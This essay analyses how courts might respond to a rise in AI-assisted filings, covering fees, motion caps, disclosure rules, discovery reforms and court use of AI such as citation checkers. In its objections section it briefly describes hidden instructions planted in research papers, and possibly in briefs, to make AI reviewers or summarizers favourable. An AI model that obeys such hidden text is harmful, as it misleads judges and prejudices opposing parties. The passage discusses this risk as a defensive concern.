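A fee that rises with each motion a party files would spare ordinary litigants. Suppose a court charged nothing for a party's first five motions, $25 for the sixth, and double the previous amount for each one after that. A party that filed ten motions would pay $775 in total, and one that filed twelve would pay $3,175. Federal district courts can't adopt such a schedule, because Congress and the Judicial Conference, the courts' policymaking body, set their fees.

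A rising fee would also need two exceptions. More than a third of pro se cases have a fee waiver, so the court would have to decide whether the waiver covers the twelfth motion as well as the first. A party that refuses to hand over documents can also force its opponent to file repeated motions to compel. Charging the opponent for those motions would reward obstruction unless the court refunded the fees for successful ones.

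Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, wants judges in England to charge for excessive filings after they are made. He argues that legal fees used to keep submissions short and that costs orders should now do so (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). English courts ordinarily make the loser pay the winner's costs, and their rules already let them penalize unreasonable conduct, so Buckland sees no need for a special rule on AI.

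Buckland proposes that courts warn parties at the start of a case that anyone may use AI, but they must check its accuracy, remove irrelevant or repetitive material, and keep documents proportionate. Unreasonable expense caused by AI could then count against them. He would be more lenient with a person who believed an AI model's mistake than with one who kept citing a case after learning it did not exist.

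The warning takes a court little work because it can send the same page to everyone, but a judge has to read the papers to decide whether they were unreasonable before ordering costs. A costs order also has little effect on a person with no money. American courts would find this approach harder to copy because each side normally pays its own lawyer, whoever wins.

### Caps on pages and motions

Page limits are common, but they control only the length of each filing, so a litigant can split a 60-page motion into three shorter ones. A cap on the number of motions limits volume more directly.

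Colm Connolly, a federal judge in Delaware, uses a version of this cap in patent cases. His standard scheduling order requires a party with several summary judgment motions to rank them. He reads them in that order, and once he denies one, he ordinarily will not read the rest. A weak motion near the top of the list can therefore keep him from reading a stronger one below it. AI can still generate an extra motion for free, but filing it is useful only if the party expects to win every motion ranked above it.

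A court could also limit how many motions a party has pending at once. If the limit were two and the judge took 60 days to rule on each, a party could file about twelve motions a year. This would slow down opponents who use AI to file quickly. Minh Vu, a lawyer who defends businesses against disability claims, says in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that her team had handled at least four cases against plaintiffs using AI without a lawyer, and that some replies arrived within an hour of her filings.

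A limit on pending motions would have to exempt responses, since a party must be able to answer what its opponent files. It would also need an exception for emergencies, because a tenant facing eviction on Friday can't wait for a ruling on an unrelated discovery motion before filing another. Litigants would call ordinary motions emergencies, but a judge can usually reject a false emergency faster than decide a full motion.

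### Permission before filing

Many federal judges in New York require a party to send a letter of about three pages before filing certain motions, such as one for summary judgment. The opponent replies at similar length, and the judge may hold a short conference. Some motions are never filed because the judge points out an obvious problem or the parties reach an agreement. But many of these judges exempt people without lawyers, and an AI model can write a three-page letter as easily as a long motion.

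Judges also have limited power to refuse motions. In *Richardson Greenshields Securities v. Lau* (1987), the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge ordinarily cannot stop a party from filing a motion that the rules allow. The main exception is a party with a demonstrated history of frivolous and vexatious litigation. A judge can use a letter to discourage a motion, but a party without that history who insists may still file it.

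English judges can restrict a party sooner than American judges can. When they dismiss an application as "totally without merit", they must record that finding and consider a civil restraint order. After two such applications, a judge can bar the party from making more in the same case without permission. The finding takes only a sentence to record, and the next judge can rely on it instead of reconstructing the party's history. American courts could record these findings too without lowering their standard for a prefiling order.

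California's vexatious-litigant law usually requires a longer history. It covers, among others, people who have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves, not counting small claims. A court can bar them from starting a new case without a lawyer unless a presiding judge approves it. It can also make them deposit money toward the defendant's expenses if the case has no reasonable chance of success.

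There is little evidence on how well these laws work. When a parliamentary committee in Victoria, Australia, reported on vexatious litigants in 2008, the state's Supreme Court had declared only about 15 people vexatious in almost eighty years, partly because only the Attorney-General could ask for a declaration. A law that reaches so few litigants can protect the people they usually sue, but it can't noticeably reduce a court's caseload.

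No study appears to have measured how total filings change when a court begins to issue these orders more readily. Comparing people's filings before and after an order would exaggerate its effect, because courts issue orders when filing is at its peak and some people would have slowed down anyway. A better study would compare people with similar filing records in courts that differ in how soon they issue orders.

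Florida judges could restrict a disbarred lawyer because of his record, but most of the recent growth comes from newcomers who have none.

### What happened when prisoners had to pay

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 combined several of these limits. Prisoners who could not afford the filing fee had often been able to sue without paying it, but the Act made them pay the full fee in installments. It also required prisoners to use the prison's own complaint process before suing, and added other new barriers.

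The first installment is 20 percent of the prisoner's average monthly deposits or average monthly balance, whichever is greater, but a prisoner with no money can still sue. After that, the prison sends the court 20 percent of each month's income whenever the account holds more than $10. A prisoner who receives $50 a month pays $10 a month, so the current $350 fee takes almost three years to pay.

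In *Bruce v. Samuels* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a prisoner must pay 20 percent of monthly income for each case with unpaid filing fees. A prisoner with five such cases can therefore lose a whole month's income. This is one of the few charges courts have used that rise with the number of cases a person files.

Courts must also screen prisoners' suits against government bodies and employees, even when the prisoner has paid the fee in full. A "three strikes" rule requires prisoners to pay the whole fee in advance if they have had three cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or failing to state a valid claim. Prisoners in imminent danger of serious physical injury are exempt from this rule.

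Prisoners filed nearly 40,000 federal civil rights and similar suits in 1995. By 2001 filings had fallen 43 percent, even though the incarcerated population had grown 23 percent, as the law professor Margo Schlanger found in *Inmate Litigation* (2003). These figures imply that filings per prisoner fell about 54 percent.

Schlanger and Giovanna Shay reported in 2008 that the cases remaining after the Act did worse, with more dismissals and fewer settlements. The remaining cases should have done better if the Act had mainly removed bad ones, so the results give no sign that the filing fee selected stronger claims. They also don't prove that the remaining claims were weaker, because the Act created new reasons to dismiss a valid claim, such as a missed deadline in the prison's complaint process, and made these cases less profitable for lawyers by limiting their fees.

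The Act's provisions all took effect at once, so the drop can't show how much the fee alone contributed. The fee would probably hold up better against AI than the other provisions, since AI can't reduce it. AI can help a prisoner with three strikes describe an ordinary complaint as an imminent danger, and a judge then has to decide whether the description is plausible.

### What happened when British tribunals charged fees

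Employment tribunals in Britain decide disputes between workers and employers. Claims were free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees to recover some of the tribunals' costs, discourage weak claims and encourage early settlement. Taking a claim to a hearing cost £390 for simple claims, such as those for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for more complicated ones, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. People with very low incomes and savings could apply for a reduction.

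After fees were introduced, the number of claims fell by 66 to 70 percent over the long term, according to the UK Supreme Court's 2017 judgment in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. Workers won a consistently smaller share of cases than before. The share settled through the official conciliation service also fell slightly, perhaps because some employers waited to see whether the worker would pay the hearing fee.

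A fall this large with no improvement in success rates suggests that the fees removed many valid claims. Suppose workers brought 60,000 claims a year before the fees and 20,000 after, and half were valid in both periods. The fees would have stopped 20,000 valid claims and 20,000 invalid ones. The actual split is uncertain, because many claims settle and because a requirement to contact the conciliation service, introduced in 2014, also changed which cases reached a tribunal.

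The tribunal fees sorted claims by size as much as by strength, which complicates Arbel's "proof of work" argument that an upfront cost will keep out people who know their claims are weak. A worker with a 90 percent chance of recovering £400 in unpaid wages had an expected recovery of £360, less than the £390 fee. A colleague with a 10 percent chance of winning £20,000 for unfair dismissal had an expected recovery of £2,000, well above the £1,200 fee. Tribunals could order a losing employer to repay the fee, which improved the first worker's expected return, but the worker had to pay it first and many employers did not pay what they owed.

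The Supreme Court unanimously struck the fees down. It held that the government's power to set fees did not allow it to prevent people from enforcing their legal rights, and that these fees did so in practice. Workers on low to middle incomes could pay only by giving up ordinary household spending. Some claims were so small that no sensible person would pay the fee to pursue them. The court also found that the higher fees for discrimination and similar claims indirectly discriminated against women, who brought a larger share of those claims.

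The judges concluded that litigation also benefits people who do not sue. Employers obey employment law partly because workers can enforce it, and many other people learn their rights from a ruling in one case. Fees based only on the benefit to the claimant do not account for these wider benefits.

The ruling still allows fees that people can reasonably afford. US constitutional law is more permissive. In *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971), the Supreme Court required states to waive divorce fees for people who could not pay, but two years later it allowed a bankruptcy fee with no waiver. An American court would therefore be less likely to strike down a high fee for an ordinary civil claim, even if the fee had the same effects.

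Claims by individual workers more than doubled within about a year of the British ruling, and the backlog grew. In October 2025 the government ruled out bringing the fees back.

### Who the limits keep out

Both experiments support the main objection to limits on filing, that they block valid claims along with invalid ones and do the most harm to people without money. A company can pay a $900 fee or hire a lawyer to sign a motion, but a tenant owed an $800 deposit may have to give up the claim.

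Supporters can reply that an overwhelmed court harms the same people. A company can wait two years for a ruling more easily than someone who has lost a job. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that Patrick Schiltz, the Minnesota judge who ordered a litigant's further filings shredded, has called AI-assisted pro se filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that AI-written complaints to British public bodies have also grown in number and length, adding to backlogs while budgets stay the same.

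The reply is correct in principle, but a delay has to be long or very harmful to outweigh exclusion. Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims worth $10,000 each, and a fee keeps out 100 of them. Those 100 lose $1 million in total. To offset that loss, faster rulings would have to be worth about $1,100 to each of the other 900. At 5 percent interest, receiving $10,000 three months sooner is worth only about $125. A faster ruling could be worth far more to someone about to lose a home, so the argument from delay is strongest in urgent cases.

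Federal data do not yet show that delay. Shah and Levy found that pro se cases were ending about as quickly as before. A high fee now would therefore exclude people to prevent a slowdown that may not happen. If waits lengthen sharply, the argument for limits will be stronger.

The design of a limit matters at least as much as its size. A fee on the first complaint affects everyone who files, including people with one good claim. A limit that starts after the fifth motion, or after two applications without merit, doesn't affect most of them. It also doesn't address growth in filings from newcomers who file once, but those filings are the hardest to call abuse.

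Federal rulemakers are working to make filing easier. Fewer than 10 percent of federal districts have allowed people without lawyers to file electronically by default, and about 15 percent have not allowed it at all, according to Federal Judicial Center research in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2023). People who file on paper have also had to send separate copies to opponents who already receive an automatic electronic notice. In 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules unanimously approved publishing proposed changes to both electronic filing and service, according to U.S. Courts.

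Having to print and mail each filing adds a little expense and effort, and dropping that requirement will probably bring in some additional filings. But the requirement is a poor way to limit filings, because getting to the post office is hardest for people who are ill, disabled or working long hours. Electronic filing also saves clerks from scanning paper. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some federal judges, including members of a new group called the Judicial AI Consortium, want courts to adapt their case management instead of restricting access.

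### Rules about using AI

Many courts have responded to AI by regulating how people write court filings. In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued the first order of this kind after two New York lawyers filed fabricated citations. Everyone appearing before him had to certify either that AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. Dozens of federal judges have since issued orders on AI.

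| What the rule requires | Example | How a court finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use or certify that a person checked it | Judge Starr's 2023 order | Detects AI text, or questions the filer |
| Do not use AI | An order by a federal judge in northern Ohio | Detects AI text, or questions the filer |
| Certify that citations exist and are accurate | Florida's 2026 rule | Looks up the citations |
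| Certify that a lawyer read the cases and crafted the arguments | A 2025 proposal to amend Rule 11 | Questions the lawyer |

O'Neal, in *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support*, describes the Ohio ban, which covers all matters before that judge. NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* reports that several other federal judges have ordered pro se litigants to disclose AI use and certify their citations. A milder notice from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says that Rule 11 already makes pro se litigants responsible for accuracy, whatever tool they use, and that a violation could lead to dismissal.

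State courts are also writing rules. In June 2025, an advisory council for New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, proposed a rule that would accept the use of AI in preparing briefs and set conditions for people who file them (*A Tool to Locate but Not Analyze*, 2025). The state courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has since published a model rule and a nationwide study of similar rules. In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's highest court is considering a verification rule to keep fabricated or misleading information out of filings (Couloumbis, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, 2026).

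In April 2026, the federal civil rules committee voted unanimously to drop from its agenda a possible rule on AI hallucinations and a proposal for mandatory assistance to pro se litigants (Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, 2026).

Six weeks later, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the committee to add a clause to Rule 11. *Rule 11(a), Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Barksdale, 2026) would require anyone presenting a paper to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." The clause would add little to the existing duty, since someone who cites a nonexistent case has rarely made a reasonable inquiry. Its main benefit would be consistency. Barksdale hopes it would keep more judges from issuing their own orders, which litigants have to find and follow separately in each court.

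The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026) lists amendments to Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55 as now open for public comment, but none to Rule 11.

None of the court orders in the table limits how much a litigant can file. A litigant can file 50 motions with an honest disclosure attached to each, and the judge still has to read them all. An AI model can write the disclosures too. Certifying that citations are accurate takes some time, but automatic citation checkers will reduce it.

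Unlike the others, the proposal in the last row would bring back some of the human work. Moseley (2025), in *Expand FRCP Rule 11 to exclude Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a lawyer cannot delegate legal research or the choice of arguments to a computer. If reading the cases and planning the argument took a lawyer four hours at $292 an hour, the proposed certification would add about $1,170 to the cost of each motion. But a judge can't see whether the lawyer spent those hours, so careless lawyers would sign without doing the work and only careful ones would bear the cost. As drafted, the certification would apply only to attorneys, not to people representing themselves.

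Some legislators want to restrict the companies that provide AI instead. O'Neal describes a New York bill that would penalize them when their chatbots do the work of licensed professionals such as lawyers, and the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress that would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of regulating chatbots. Such laws could reduce bad filings but also deprive people with valid claims of useful help. Determined filers could still run a downloadable model on their own computers.

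### Enforcing disclosure with detectors

A disclosure rule is hard to enforce against people who ignore it. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, 700 written without AI and 300 with it, and half of the AI users disclose it. The court runs the other 850 filings through a detector that catches 80 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 percent of human text. The detector flags 120 filings correctly and 14 wrongly, so about one accusation in ten is false. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of human text instead, 70 accusations are false, more than a third of the total.

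These rates are invented, but the Stanford researchers' results show that a detector's settings can greatly change its output. A court couldn't safely punish anyone on a flag alone. It would have to order an explanation, read the response and make a finding, which could take longer than ruling on the original motion. Someone who wrote a filing without AI may also have no way to prove it.

Opponents would have a reason to raise these accusations. ArentFox Schiff advises defense lawyers to look for fabricated citations and obviously frivolous claims to "capitalize on the emerging local rules prohibiting the use of these tools". Some of the resulting motions would expose real misconduct, but others would lead to disputes over who wrote a filing when the judge only needs to know whether it is correct, much like the satellite litigation that followed the 1983 version of Rule 11.

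If disclosing AI use attracts extra scrutiny and failing to disclose it usually goes unnoticed, people may learn to stay silent. Some scholars also worry that the orders discourage self-represented litigants from using AI at all, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. As AI becomes part of ordinary word processors and legal research tools, nearly everyone will have to disclose it, so judges will learn very little from the disclosure.

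## Proposals that restructure discovery and add court capacity

Fees and filing caps restrict access to the courts. Other proposals would let people file as they do now. Some would change who sees discovery requests and who pays for them, and others would help courts get through more work.

### Putting discovery on the docket

Lahav proposes that parties file every discovery request and response with the court. The federal rules once required something close to this, but storing the paper documents became a problem, and since 2000 the rules have kept most discovery documents off the docket. Electronic filing has solved the storage problem, and a judge who likes the proposal can order parties to file these documents without waiting for a rule amendment.

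Lahav's model order gives each kind of paper a standard label so that researchers can count them. Parties would file a list of the documents they disclosed, not the documents themselves. For each deposition, they would file a short letter giving its date and length. Lahav expects the letter to take a paralegal five to ten minutes. A party could ask the judge to seal or redact anything confidential.

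Lahav assumes judges would seldom read the requests, but expects lawyers to hold back the most outrageous ones if a judge might see them. Lawyers could also negotiate by letter or telephone before sending a formal request, so some activity would not appear on the docket.

If discovery requests multiplied tenfold, docketing them would reveal the increase but do little to stop it. It would still help with abuse by volume, because judges now see only disputed requests and would then see the total. For example, software could list the cases with more than 100 requests, and a magistrate judge could call a conference in each. Arguments about sealing might multiply too, and a judge would have to rule on them.

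Standard labels could also fill a gap in the data on sanctions. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only for bankruptcy cases. It does not systematically track what judges do about AI in filings.

In 2018, Lahav suggested a pilot in a few districts, but no court seems to have run one. A pilot started now would have no figures from before generative AI, so researchers would have to compare courts with and without the order.

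### Making the requester pay

In the 1990s, law and economics scholars Robert Cooter and Daniel Rubinfeld proposed that the responding party pay for discovery up to a set amount and the requester pay for anything beyond it.

This changes the incentives in the earlier settlement example, where a plaintiff gained $20,000 by sending requests that would cost the defendant $40,000 to answer. With a $10,000 allowance, the plaintiff would have to pay the other $30,000. The defendant would then settle for up to $70,000 and the plaintiff for as little as $10,000, so sending the requests would lower the midpoint from $50,000 to $40,000. The plaintiff could gain at most $5,000, by sending requests that cost exactly $10,000 to answer.

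A requester-pays rule should therefore work well even if requests increase tenfold. If the requests would cost $400,000 to answer, the plaintiff would owe $390,000 and would presumably withdraw most of them, without a judge having to weigh each one.

Judges would still have to settle disputes over how much to reimburse. A party that expects reimbursement has little reason to search cheaply, and might pay people to review documents when AI would cost much less. Courts could reimburse only what the cheapest reliable method would have cost, but the parties would then argue about which method that was.

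A bigger problem, as with low caps, is that the party with the least money often needs the most information and might use up its allowance before finding what it needs. Judges could raise the allowance for that party, but they would then be deciding proportionality again.

Discovery can also benefit people outside the case. Lahav describes how DuPont executives doubled the company's use of a toxic chemical, C8, in 1984, although its legal and medical teams had recommended stopping. The company hid the danger for years, and about 3,500 people living near one plant developed diseases linked to the chemical. Under a strict requester-pays rule, a plaintiff would bear the whole cost of a search that protects thousands of others, so plaintiffs would request too few of these searches.

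Courts have used limited versions of the idea. Texas makes the requester pay for extraordinary steps to retrieve electronic data. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal judge made an employee suing the bank pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching backup tapes, while the bank paid for its lawyers' review. When the federal rules committee added cost allocation to Rule 26(c) in 2015, it said that shifting costs to the requester should not become common practice. No jurisdiction seems to have adopted a general allowance of the kind Cooter and Rubinfeld proposed.

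### Automatic disclosure in place of requests

If each side must hand over a standard set of documents without being asked, the opponent has less to request. England's Business and Property Courts tested a system like this from 2019 and made it permanent in 2022. Each side normally provides the documents it relies on and the key documents its opponent needs to understand the case. It must also disclose documents it knows to be harmful to its case. A party that wants its opponent to search more widely needs the court's approval.

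American federal courts tried a broad version of mandatory disclosure in 1993, but many districts opted out, and a 2000 amendment narrowed the rule to evidence that a party may use to support its own case. A later pilot in Arizona and Illinois, which again covered evidence harmful to the party disclosing it, had encouraging results.

Automatic disclosure handles a tenfold increase in discovery requests only if it replaces those requests or if courts combine it with a low cap on later ones. It did not replace requests in the American pilots. Utah combines disclosure with a low cap.

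The party with the documents also decides which ones it has to disclose. The juice manufacturer that hid the Army's inspection letter might have hidden it under any of these rules. Lahav cites a 1980 study in which 95 percent of lawyers had worked on a case that settled without the opponent learning "arguably significant" information. Cheap AI review makes it harder for a company to claim it could not have found a harmful document, but the opponent still has to learn the document exists.

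### Private discovery referees

Federal judges can already appoint a special master, often a retired judge or private lawyer, to handle disputes that the district's own judges cannot deal with effectively and in time. The parties pay, and the judge divides the fee according to their means, the amount at stake and which party was more responsible for the need to appoint a master. California's state courts can appoint discovery referees on similar terms.

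In the earlier example of 200 document requests, the judge spent six hours on the 50 that remained in dispute. If a referee did that work at a hypothetical $500 an hour, the parties would pay $3,000. If the plaintiff sent 2,000 requests and the same share remained in dispute, the referee would need 51 hours and charge $25,500. The parties' money, rather than the judge's time, would then limit how many disputes the court could handle.

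If the parties split the referee's fee equally, a rich party could drain a poor one's funds by starting disputes. Charging the loser would discourage this, but wouldn't work against someone who cannot pay. Referees therefore suit disputes between companies better than cases with a pro se litigant.

| Proposal | Who decides what to produce | Who pays | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery docketing | The parties, with the judge able to look | Each side, a small amount | On paper |
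| Requester pays beyond an allowance | The requester, by choosing what is worth the price | The responding party, then the requester | Limited versions in use |
| Automatic disclosure | The party with the documents | The same party | Piloted in the US, permanent in some English courts |
| Private referee | The referee, subject to the judge's review | The parties, in shares the judge sets | In use, mainly for large disputes |

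### Adding capacity to the courts

None of these discovery reforms helps a judge who has too many complaints and motions to read. Arbel considers five responses to an increase in litigation: raising barriers, waiting, banning or labeling AI text, spending much more, and using AI inside the courts.

Courts absorbed earlier tools such as LexisNexis and LegalZoom without a crisis, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. Arbel replies that AI's unreliability is a reason to start testing it now, before courts have to depend on it. Even if Congress abolished civil legal aid and gave the federal courts all of its funding (about $2.7 billion a year), their annual budget of about $9.4 billion would rise by less than 30 percent.

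Arbel therefore favors using AI in the courts, mostly for routine work. Software could summarize each document when a party files it, pull out important passages, and answer a judge's plain-language questions, such as whether a brief mentions the statute of limitations. Arbel compares this to having a diligent lawyer "of middling ability" always on call, and says judges should verify any answer they rely on.

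Early docket activity in federal civil cases has grown by an estimated 45 percent. If judicial work grew equally, judges would have to spend about 31 percent less time on each docket entry to keep up. If reading, research and drafting take up 60 percent of that time, which is a guess, AI tools would have to cut the time spent on those tasks by about half.

Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, and sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special procedures for sorting cases. They also raise the possibility of a new court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI if lower courts are already overloaded.

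Magistrate judges can already decide a whole civil case, but only if the parties consent. Without consent, a magistrate judge can only recommend how to rule on a motion that would end the case, and a district judge must review afresh any part a party objects to. AI makes objections easier to write, so referring these motions to magistrate judges could save less time than it used to.

A new federal court would need an act of Congress. The Constitution also limits what federal judges without life tenure can decide without the parties' consent, and it guarantees a jury trial in many suits for money. Nobody has tried the idea in federal court.

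More judging capacity also wouldn't help defendants who have to answer the new suits. Shah and Levy worry particularly about federal agencies, since many of the fastest-growing types of pro se case are against the government. An agency that cannot hire more lawyers could fall behind even if the court keeps up.

### Whether federal judges may draft with AI

Shah and Levy write that 2024 guidance prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. If so, courts would need permission to adopt much of what Arbel recommends.

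The official description does not support this. The judiciary has not published the guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story. But the letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts summarizes it. The judiciary's AI task force developed the interim guidance, which went to all federal courts on July 31, 2025, not in 2024. It contains suggestions and is meant to allow use of AI and experiments with it.

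It cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. It also advises users to check everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use. The letter mentions no ban on drafting, but a court could still impose one, since the guidance encourages courts to consider defining which tasks their approved tools may do.

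Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that some federal judges are already exploring AI for drafting jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A shortage of reliable tools and training therefore seems a bigger obstacle to judges' use of AI than national policy.

### How courts use AI now

More than 60 percent of federal judges have used AI at least once in their work, according to a law professor quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). That figure could include judges who tried it once and stopped. A survey of 135 judges in San Diego County drew replies from only 10 to 12 percent, or about 15 people. Several judges there had stopped using AI after it gave them inaccurate information.

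Some of the largest uses of AI in the courts are clerical, saving staff time without affecting who wins. InternetUA reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against local procedural and technical requirements. In the Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals last year, AI also turns handwritten papers into readable text.

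Official policies generally allow AI to assist judges but not to replace them. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) describes a "cautious but positive" approach and requires robust testing. *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025) outlines a California rule that required courts to adopt a generative AI policy by December 2025 unless they prohibit its use. The rule covers court staff, and it covers judges only for work other than deciding cases. In November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member committee to study safe uses of AI.

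Training varies more from court to court. New Jersey built its own AI system and teaches judges to use it, but many other courts offer no guidance, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. Judges have started to teach one another through the Judicial AI Consortium, which had 325 members when MLex published *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Saxena reports that the National Center for State Courts has built a practice environment for judges. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure one, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the most advanced models.

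### Automatic citation checks

Checking citations is a good early use for AI because a person can verify the answer, and it is still necessary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

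The Princeton team then tested whether AI could find such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case had decided. The table shows how GPT-5 performed when it could search legal databases and the web.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Database lookup | Over 80% |
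| The citation belongs to a different case | Database lookup | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Opinion with official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation is altered | Text of the opinion | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | Text of the opinion, read in context | 83% |

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports that GPT-5 found every nonexistent case and 97 percent of mismatched names in an earlier set of results. Page numbers are hard to check, mainly because free databases often lack them.

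False alarms are a bigger problem than missed errors. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the errors, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained a real one. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76 percent of the passages it flagged but found only 63 percent of the errors.

About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, far more than in a typical brief. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of correct citations, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about 16 citations in a brief with 40 citations and one error, and Claude Code would wrongly flag two or three. Stronger models have come out since, so current tools may do better.

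Failure to find a case in a database is also weak proof that it was fabricated. The test included 132 real citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, missed. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them as fabricated, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A court that rejected filings automatically would punish some people for citing real but obscure cases. It could instead ask the filer for copies of the cases it couldn't find, which an honest filer could provide in a few minutes.

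Liu and colleagues also recommend free public access to all case law. Canada has a free database that covers nearly all recent decisions, so courts there can reasonably expect a person without a lawyer to look up a case. In the United States, commercial services can charge up to $100 per search.

Courts could run these checks when they receive a filing. Liu and colleagues point to a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that uses AI to look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. More filings would require more checking, but if false alarms were rare, most of the added work would be computing rather than staff time. However, even a perfect checker would not flag a pointless motion if its citations were accurate.

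### Structured online forms

Forms that ask for specific facts in separate boxes with length limits can reduce how much a court has to read. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has used online questions to guide people through small claims since 2017, and England has an online service for money claims. Saxena reports that Florida has a multilingual chatbot that helps people without lawyers with court filings.

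Forms should reduce the work each claim creates, because software can check dates and amounts and flag missing answers, and a judge can find each fact in the same place every time. They won't reduce the number of claims, because AI can fill in a form as easily as it can write a complaint.

Forms work well for claims that follow a pattern, such as an unpaid deposit. People with unusual claims still need room to explain them, and AI could fill that space with irrelevant arguments.

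### Tests of AI on judges' own work

Reading and sorting are easier to hand over to AI than deciding cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o's decisions depended on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the reverse was true of the judges.

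Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

These results suggest that AI can apply a clear rule to agreed facts very consistently. They don't settle whether AI should decide cases, because a judge who departs from a rule may be making a mistake or avoiding an unjust result. The experiments also used tidy materials, whereas a court may have to find one good claim among thirty bad ones in a rambling complaint.

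*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes a benchmark closer to everyday court work. For each of 3,396 claims about court decisions, a model must determine whether the decision supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The decisions contradict half the claims, and some of the others contain plausible details that the decisions never mention. A court could test a summarizing tool this way before buying it.

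A more direct test would use motions that judges have already decided. One group of judges would read the full papers, and another would read AI summaries with access to the originals. Researchers could compare how long each group took, how often they reached the same result, and whether the summaries led judges to miss any good arguments.

### Objections to using AI in court

A mistake in a widely used tool would affect many more people than a mistake by one clerk. If a national screening model wrongly marked 1 percent of non-prisoner pro se cases as frivolous, it would mislabel about 420 a year at 2025 volumes. Supporters can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct than thousands of different human ones, but someone has to look for it. Courts could have people review a random sample of the cases the model marked as frivolous.

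Judges may also trust the software too much (automation bias). *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that in October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors, including misquoted state law. Neither draft had gone through the judge's usual review. Telling busy people to check everything is a weak safeguard, since they turn to AI because they lack time. A judge could form a tentative view before seeing the AI's answer, or the court could plant occasional errors to see whether anyone catches them.

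The law professor Richard Re warns that judges who stop writing their own opinions may also reason less carefully. Arbel accepts this objection to AI that drafts whole opinions but thinks it is a weak objection to using AI for summaries and searches.

Litigants will also write filings to influence the software that summarizes them. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them, and a litigant could put similar text in a brief. Courts can remove hidden text, but can't easily stop someone from learning which phrases make a summary more favorable. Showing the summary to both sides would help, because the opponent has a strong reason to point out errors. That safeguard fails if the opponent has no lawyer or relies on the same model.

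Finally, people may not feel heard by a machine. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that ordinary people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or explained its decision more clearly. The law professor Aziz Huq has examined whether people have a right to a human decision. To address this concern, Arbel would keep a human judge in charge and compare AI with what courts would otherwise do. He argues that a high filing fee also works like an algorithm, one that turns people away without considering their case.
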